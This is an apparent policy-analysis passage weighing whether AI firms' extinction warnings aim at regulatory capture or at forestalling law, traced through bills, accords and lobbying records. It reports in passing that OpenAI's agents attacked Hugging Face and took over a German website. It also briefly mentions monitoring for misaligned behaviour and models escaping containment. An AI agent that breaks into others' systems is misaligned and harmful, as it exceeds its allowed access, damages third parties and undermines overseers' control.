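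Kayser-Bril makes the fullest historical case. He recounts that American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against cigarettes by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and Meta and YouTube still argue in court that the evidence of harm from their products is too weak. AI companies, he argues, do the opposite and fill public debate with talk of possible future harms. He points out that neither a 2016 American government document on AI risks nor a 2021 European Commission one mentions the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the Statement on AI Risk and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

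The sequence is suggestive but does not show that the statement caused the weakening. ChatGPT came out between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, giving officials a separate reason to worry about more powerful systems. Kayser-Bril also credits the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not write it. Unlike the Commission's original draft, the final AI Act puts extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, so concern about large-scale risks also added to the law.

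Some experts worried about distraction before the companies began to warn of catastrophe. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews from before ChatGPT in which people who studied AI said that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract from more pressing issues. They mostly blamed Hollywood and science fiction. Talk of extinction could therefore crowd out other subjects without any company intending it.

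Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract the public from AI's present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no news headlines. The other participants saw five, with their opening lines, about either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of doing, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

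The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
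|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could expect three or four to look significant by chance even if none was true. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the one result that supports the distraction argument, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, and it did not recur in the larger experiment the following month. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

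The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about discrimination or misinformation, but they don't show what months of such headlines would do. They also used a rating scale, on which someone can give both extinction and misinformation nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper that puts one on its front page has less room for the other.

A company worried about regulation has even less need to change the public's ratings. It needs a committee chairman to work on one bill instead of another, and he has limited staff and hearing days, and lobbyists competing for his attention. Voters may care most about discrimination while the committee in charge of AI spends its time on biological weapons. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that discussion of existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by late 2023, although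 respondents a few months later still thought present harms were the more likely danger.

Even on a legislature's agenda, attention to extinction need not displace other harms. A committee that holds ten hearings on AI and gives three to extinction has seven left for other harms. If alarm about AI persuades it to hold fifteen, with five on extinction, it has ten left, as many as if nobody had mentioned extinction. Legislators can also guard against distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords report that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, while accepting that catastrophe could not be ruled out. Counting hearings, staff and clauses in bills before and after the warnings would test the distraction argument much better than opinion surveys.

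### Offering safeguards in place of law

A company that admits an obvious danger and shows legislators its own safeguards may persuade them that a law can wait, whereas denying the danger invites them to act. Voluntary safeguards suit the company better than a law would, because it writes them, can change them and pays no fine for breaking them. It therefore has a reason to warn of the danger, provided it can present itself as the solution.

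Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, develop a version of this argument from legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing programs. Wu distinguished avoiding an existing law from changing it, for example by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical safeguards can do both. If a messaging company encrypts its users' messages so that even it cannot read them, it avoids the expense of answering police requests for them. A company that develops its own tests for dangerous AI can persuade governments to rely on those tests instead of binding rules.

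Yew and Judge's main example is the if-then commitment, a company's promise to add certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. In their account, companies make two claims that reinforce each other: the tests are rigorous, so the public can rely on them, and the science behind them is "nascent", so governments should fund more research before writing detailed laws. OpenAI used the word in a 2023 submission to the American government. Amodei used it in a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, writing that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's assurance to customers in 2023 that its first such policy would not affect current uses of Claude. Such a promise lets a company look responsible while giving up little, at least until a model reaches the level that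 triggers the protections.

They worry that government testers can become part of the same arrangement. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. In those cases, the public knows that a model was tested but not whether the test made any difference.

These examples show how safeguards could hold back a law, but not that they did, or that companies adopted them for that purpose. Yew and Judge say the safeguards may still work. Amodei may also have been right about the science, in which case a detailed law written in 2024 would have required poor tests. If his argument was an excuse, we would expect him to keep making it even as the tests improved, so whether he dropped it is better evidence of his motive. By November 2026 he was calling for compulsory testing.

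A company can also hold back regulation without warning of catastrophe. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final law contains an open-source exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for similar exceptions to SB 1047. Yew and Judge treat openness and safety testing as two routes to lighter regulation, and Meta chose openness while its leaders dismissed talk of extinction.

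Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, accused Amodei in an article in the autumn of 2026 of using apocalyptic warnings to propose that AI companies police themselves, while the government only grants an antitrust exemption and negotiates with China. She cites Meta as a precedent. The company began to set up its own oversight in about 2018, but she writes that these measures seemed intended to forestall government scrutiny, and that jury trials have since revealed that Meta was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

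Khan also argues that existing laws already apply to AI companies. Product liability law covers dangerous goods, negligence law covers carelessness, and consumer protection law can apply when a company fails to take adequate precautions. She wants prosecutors to use these laws now and Congress to consider mandatory testing, truly independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

Her summary fits Amodei's September plan fairly well, but not the one he published in November, which shares her demand for compulsory testing. The comparison with Meta is also imperfect, because Meta, as she describes it, hid harm from the public, whereas the AI companies announce the danger themselves. Their warnings could hurt them under the laws she lists, since a company that has publicly warned about its product will find it hard to argue in court that it could not have foreseen an accident.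 Voluntary standards might partly protect it, however, because courts often look at an industry's usual practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for advanced AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

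The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls on their models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal and outside reviewers

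They also promised to meet to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

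The accord suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation very well, because it let them choose their own auditors and the president praised them for doing so. But it probably did not prevent any federal law, because Trump already opposed regulating AI and his administration had not adopted the plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA. The accord would be more useful to the companies if they later cited it to Congress or the states as a reason to wait. However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line from the accord saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The line commits nobody to supporting such a law, but anyone who wants one can quote it to the companies.

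The list of signatories counts against the idea that warnings lead to lenient treatment. Zuckerberg and Huang had dismissed or played down the danger, and they got the same terms as Amodei. They may, however, have benefited from his warnings without giving any of their own. Once one company has alarmed the public and offered safeguards, every company can adopt the same safeguards and receive the same leniency.

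Even sincere warnings can forestall law. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator he quotes, agrees that Anthropic's employees are sincere but thinks the company does harm anyway. Shapira argues that if people who are so worried about AI are still building it, everyone else will conclude that building it must be acceptable.

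### More law or less

Sacks accuses Anthropic of frightening governments into regulating, whereas Khan accuses its chief executive of trying to keep regulation in the industry's own hands. These charges imply opposite behaviour. A company that wants regulation to keep its rivals out needs a law with real force, while one that only wants to avoid regulation needs legislators to do little or nothing.

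| Proposal | A company that wants to keep rivals out | A company that wants to avoid law | A company that mainly wants safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Signs, then asks for a compulsory version | Signs, then cites it as a reason to wait | Signs, then asks for a compulsory version |
| Compulsory tests before release | Supports them, especially if it helps to write them | Opposes or delays them | Supports them if the tests work |
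| Exemption for small developers | Resists it | Hardly cares, unless the exemption helps a bill to pass | Accepts it if small developers are not building dangerous models |
| Evaluators it cannot choose or dismiss | Accepts them if they burden rivals more | Opposes them | Accepts them |

The same evidence can therefore support one accusation and weaken the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company signs a voluntary accord and then asks for compulsory testing. A company that wants to avoid law would sign with probability 0.9 and ask for compulsory testing with probability 0.1. For a company that wants to keep rivals out, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. Someone who starts at even odds between the two motives should favour avoiding law by 1.8 to 1 after the signing, then keeping rivals out by more than 3 to 1 after the request for testing. A critic who counts both acts as proof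 of bad faith has switched from one theory to the other. The request would also fit a company that mainly wants safety, and its attitude to small developers would help to distinguish that motive from a wish to keep rivals out.

Anthropic's public statements have moved toward supporting binding rules. Its 2024 letter asking California not to legislate too prescriptively is what Yew and Judge would expect from a company that wanted to avoid law. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests that could block a model, which fits Sacks's theory better. But he did so after the midterm elections, when investors expected a Democratic-led Congress to regulate AI anyway. A company that can no longer prevent a law may ask for a mild one to head off something worse, such as the ban that Casar and Sanders propose. If that was Amodei's reason, his support for binding rules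 should have grown only as they became more likely.

A company can also pursue both aims at once, for example through a federal law that burdens its rivals but preempts stricter state laws, or through a private standards body that customers treat as compulsory and no government supervises.

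## What the companies supported and opposed, bill by bill

The changes a company requests to a bill show which duties it would rather not have. Since 2023 OpenAI has asked in turn for government licensing, relief from state laws, and mandatory national rules. Anthropic backed California's SB 53 before its rivals did, but it got an earlier California bill softened, and in 2026 it drafted a federal bill that safety advocates found too weak. Google and Meta have mostly resisted state laws, often through trade associations. Most of the changes these companies sought would have helped their large rivals as much as themselves.

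### A licence in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license work on models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. The agency would also set safety standards, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check compliance. He said he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records that OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year.

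A licence would have added duties for OpenAI and its closest competitors. It could also have kept out later entrants, though firms far behind the frontier would have been exempt. The request placed no burden on OpenAI because no bill was pending.

Two years later Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before releasing powerful AI. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Meta were giving away capable models, so a licence would have protected OpenAI from more competition than in 2023. If he had wanted licensing to limit competition, he had more reason than before to keep asking for it. But the government had changed. Axios (2025) described the leading companies as moving from "begging for regulation and warning of dangers" to promising growth and victory over China. Altman may have changed his mind about licences, but the shift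 is also consistent with OpenAI adjusting its message to whoever is in power.

OpenAI had meanwhile sought lighter regulation in Europe. In June 2023 *Time* magazine reported, from documents it had obtained, that the company had lobbied the European Commission over the AI Act. Legislators were considering whether to class general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have brought strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself high-risk, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Adopting that position would have reduced the duties of every company that made such models, including Google, and left more of the burden on the businesses that used them. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class these models as high-risk, though it gave their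 makers separate duties.

OpenAI wrote its paper before ChatGPT came out and eight months before Altman asked for a licence, so the contrast with his Senate testimony is less stark than it looks. But Altman was more enthusiastic about a proposed agency than about the Act, which was nearly finished. Eight days after the hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon added that it had no plans to leave.

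Mistral, a young French developer of open-weight models, lobbied hard against the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, and France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead. Rules that protect incumbents would be expected to draw opposition from entrants like Mistral and support from incumbents, but OpenAI and Google had also lobbied for lighter rules.

The companies split in July 2025 over a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they obey the Act. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first American company to sign. Anthropic and Google also signed, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

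### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases, was close to what Altman had described to the Senate, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. On 21 August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with risks to national security. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were, and that OpenAI had not criticized any of its provisions. Meta complained that developers who gave a model away could be liable for what other people did with it. Defeating the bill would have spared all the frontier developers the same duties.

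In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if Senator Scott Wiener amended it. The original bill would have let the state sue over negligent safety practices even if no catastrophe followed. Anthropic wanted the state to sue only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan. It also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted much of this. CoinGeek quotes him as saying that the amendments did "not reflect 100 percent of the changes requested by Anthropic" but addressed its core concerns. In a second letter, on 21 August, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

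These amendments lightened Anthropic's duties and its rivals' equally. They also removed the new agency, which a company hoping to block new competitors should have wanted to keep, because an agency can gain the power to turn them away. The request looks much more like an attempt to weaken the law than to block competitors. Anthropic explained that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, and that the threat of liability would encourage companies to find out.

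That explanation is reasonable for ordinary accidents but weaker for catastrophes. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less than the harm warrants. If Anthropic was as worried about catastrophe as it said, it should have found this troubling.

Musk endorsed SB 1047 a few days before the final vote, even though xAI would have had to comply with it. That is some evidence that he was sincere. But the bill would also have slowed OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

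### Fifty laws, one law or none

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. The submission, by its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), opens with a line from Trump's executive order on American "global dominance". OpenAI complained of 781 AI bills pending in the states and asked the federal government to exempt companies from state laws on frontier model security if they joined a voluntary federal partnership. Google asked for preemption of state rules on frontier AI at the same time. The proposals would have freed both companies and their large rivals from state duties without imposing compulsory federal ones.

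The stated reason was the burden of obeying fifty different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. Nearly all of the enacted laws cover subjects such as deepfakes rather than catastrophic risk. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the association, also expects states to define AI products differently, which would leave developers unsure of what they must do.

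The burden of state laws on frontier models depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state's law costs a developer $10 million a year and that each further state copying it adds $500,000 for separate filings. All fifty laws would cost $34.5 million a year, about 0.05 per cent of annual revenue of $65 billion. Few companies of that size would spend years lobbying to save so little. They have more to fear from one large state passing a much stricter law, such as one that lets the state block models, and preemption would prevent that too.

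In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group with technology-industry backing, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* that the ban had "a real shot". The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

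Amodei had opposed the ban in the *New York Times* in June, calling it too blunt. He proposed a federal transparency standard that could then supersede state laws. The ban would have freed Anthropic from state regulation for a decade and required nothing in return, so a company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation should have supported it or kept quiet. A company that wanted state laws to keep out competitors might also have opposed the ban, but the leading state bills exempted small developers.

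Supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defence bill and failed in December 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames both defeats on the lack of a meaningful federal standard. It reports that Nathan Leamer, who ran a group financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had by then endorsed rules that would have seemed excessive six months earlier.

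Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law, which eased the requirements on every developer it covered, not just xAI. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

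### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter, alongside AI safety groups and labour organizations. Two industry groups opposed the bill outright. Three more opposed it unless legislators amended it, including Schruers's association, which has Google and Meta as members. The United States Studies Centre describes OpenAI and Meta as giving the law "soft support" while warning about a patchwork of state rules.

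OpenAI's support was even weaker before the law passed. On 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that Lehane did not name the bill but argued that any company meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with state rules. OpenAI had already signed the European code and a testing agreement with the federal government, so it would have benefited at once. Anthropic would have benefited equally, and Meta, which had refused the European code, probably less. The final law makes a much narrower concession by letting California accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports.

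Other changes helped every developer. According to the Assembly's analysis, an amendment means developers don't have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office. The San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators also weakened a requirement to report hacking.

Anthropic already published a safety framework, so SB 53 required little change from it. Its support for the bill would have been stronger evidence of sincerity if the law had required something new. That support is poor evidence that Anthropic wanted to hurt competitors, because those large enough to face the law's main duties were already doing much of what it required.

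New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark said then that Anthropic had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad and might endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsors answered that they had written it to spare those companies. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would be unlikely to raise Clark's objection, but the objection is also useful to a large company that wants a milder bill. Andreessen Horowitz argued that New York's and California's proposals risked violating constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce.

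Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed the law and called on Congress to follow. Because the changes reduced every large developer's duties, the companies' welcome doesn't show whether they would have supported the original.

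### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI endorsed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as common frameworks for the states. It also supported preempting state laws on the same risks once Congress had passed a comprehensive federal framework. Its support for SB 315 matters because that law, unlike the other two, will require OpenAI to undergo a yearly independent audit.

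In August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. It proposed that developers monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The July attack had triggered no disclosure rule (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) treats the request as a break with the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules. The proposal would have added duties for both OpenAI and its rivals, but OpenAI had just expanded its own monitoring, so a competitor that had not would have had more work to do.

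On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He wrote that the rules should cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and should not entrench incumbents. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and that the rules requested here resembled European ones that Brussels had just agreed to scale back.

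Stanciuc lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's requests. But Lehane describes that test as a step OpenAI had imposed on its own model, Astra, before using it more widely inside the company. He would require every developer to monitor for misaligned behaviour and prove that its safeguards are effective. These rules would do less to keep rivals out than a compulsory test, because a test can stop a release and monitoring need not delay one. He also said that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress, but he endorsed none by name.

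Lehane wanted companies to give prompt written notice to anyone whose systems their models had broken into. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* describes a recent Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website that spring and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI was asking for a rule that its recent conduct might have broken. Its leaders may have learned from the mistake, or they may have wanted to propose a rule before angry legislators wrote a harsher one.

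The same essay endorsed four California bills, and Lehane admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, so OpenAI's support came too late to have much influence. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 creates a process for designating independent assessors but does not itself require developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors before 2029. AB 1864, on screening for biological threats, would mainly burden companies that make synthetic DNA. Only SB 1119, which covers chatbots used by children, would have directly given OpenAI substantial new duties.

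Lehane now writes that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That is true of 2026, but in the summer before the law passed, the company was trying to have compliance with other frameworks accepted in place of compliance with the bill.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's rival bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. The draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists the technology trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council among its supporters, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, criticized its preemption clause. Safety groups objected too. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of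 state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the draft would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the preemption so that it would block only new state requirements on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Much of the bill was acceptable to the industry. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, says that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

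Anthropic nevertheless circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft turned a framework the company had released in June into legislative text. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers developers of very large models who have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These thresholds exempt startups but cover a heavily funded laboratory with no sales, which falls outside the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers.

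| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks and proves its case |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by the government | Registered, but able to certify themselves |
| Raising standards later | Officials set minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Only Congress could set standards for evaluators or safe models |
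| State laws on frontier risk | No new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Overridden on the same subjects; state courts and legislatures could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that helped sponsor SB 53, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Bullock warned that without licences, auditors would compete to be cheap and undemanding.

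Hashim thinks the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Bullock calling it "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

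The draft would have imposed lighter duties than the FRONTIER Act on Anthropic and every large rival. It would also have barred every agency except the Commerce Department from seeking to suspend models, which suited Anthropic in particular because the government had made it suspend its newest models for nearly three weeks in June. The FRONTIER Act also limits this power to the Commerce Secretary, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but the Secretary could issue a 45-day order on a preliminary finding, without first going to court. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

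A company sincerely worried about AI can still reasonably want a judge between itself and officials who have just shut down its products. But Anthropic let that interest limit a power that, by its own account of the danger, the government may urgently need. The draft is poor evidence for the entry-barrier theory, since a company seeking protection from competitors would have preferred strict inspectors and an agency that could easily block a model.

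Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicted Anthropic's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with that statement if it was a strong federal law, which its critics denied. Within days of the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

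On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

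In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for a federal floor and for regulators with the power to block models, neither of which was in Anthropic's October draft. He may have changed his position in response to critics, or because he saw what kind of bill the new Congress was likely to pass.

The redraft is a clear test of the companies' complaint about fifty laws. At a Washington debate on 1 December, Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wanted a harmonized national approach. A floor would give developers only a common minimum. To support the redraft, OpenAI would have to accept less preemption than it asked for in its June agenda.

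### Chips and open weights

Anthropic has also campaigned to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 it supported a Biden administration rule that limited chip exports to most of the world, and it asked for a lower limit on how many chips buyers in many countries could get without a licence. Google, which rents computing power to customers abroad, had complained that the rule put too great a burden on American cloud companies. Trump dropped the rule in May 2025. That December he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, and Amodei has compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

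Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November members of both parties were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

The security argument for the ban is that fewer chips would slow China's military and AI laboratories, which would also give American companies more room to slow down themselves. The commercial argument is that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose cheap or free models compete with Claude, need chips to train and run those models. Nvidia may also sell the chips it cannot sell in China to American customers, possibly at a lower price. A company could therefore support the ban for either security or commercial reasons alone.

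Export controls hold back some of Anthropic's foreign rivals but do not protect it from OpenAI or an American startup. They also hurt Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic with chips and promised in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Amodei made his North Korea comparison two months later. Offending a supplier and investor is some evidence that he meant it, though Nvidia has good reasons to keep a large customer regardless.

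Security arguments and business interests also coincide on open-weight models. Anthropic keeps Claude closed, and in 2025 Amodei called the distinction between open and closed models a red herring, saying that a model's quality was what mattered. If regulators agreed and gave both kinds of model the same tests, open models would be more likely to fail. Meta resisted rules that would have made it responsible for downloaded copies of its models, which fit both its stated belief in openness and its practice of releasing models for free.

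OpenAI was a plausible target when Ng accused companies in 2023 of using fear to avoid competing with open source, because it kept its leading models closed. But it released new open-weight models in August 2025, and Lehane wrote in September 2026 that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost and control, away from the frontier. If he is right, OpenAI gave up little by taking this position, because frontier rules would not apply to those models anyway. Still, Ng's theory predicts that OpenAI would take the opposite position.

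### Which motive each position fits

A dash in the table means that the companies took no clear public position.

| Bill or rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Signed the code of practice | Lobbied against the high-risk label; signed the code | Google signed the code; Meta refused |
| SB 1047 | Had it softened, then cautiously favoured it | Opposed | Both opposed |
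| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Opposed | Had asked for preemption | Lobbied for the ban |
| SB 53 | Supported before it passed | Asked for other frameworks to count; later wanted it tougher | Trade group opposed it unless amended; Meta later gave soft support |
| RAISE Act | Called it too broad; welcomed the softened version | Welcomed the softened version | — |
| Illinois SB 315 | Its draft federal bill would have overridden it | Supported | — |
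| SB 813 and AB 1405 | — | Endorsed after they passed | — |
| FRONTIER Act | Circulated a weaker bill, then asked for a federal floor | Wanted mandatory rules but named no bill | — |
| Chip export controls | Wanted them tighter | — | Google objected to the 2025 rule |

Altman's 2023 call for AI licensing never became a bill, but it fits the entry-barrier theory better than anything in the table. Support for export controls fits a version of that theory in which the barrier is meant for Chinese rivals, but it fits sincere concern equally well.

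The wish to forestall regulation fits more of the rows, including OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, its opposition to SB 1047 and its 2025 request for preemption, as well as Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 and its October draft. Google's record on SB 1047 deserves the same suspicion as OpenAI's, since Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. Meta's leaders dismissed that danger, so their opposition to the bill was consistent with their stated views, but they would have had the same commercial reasons to oppose it if they had privately feared catastrophe.

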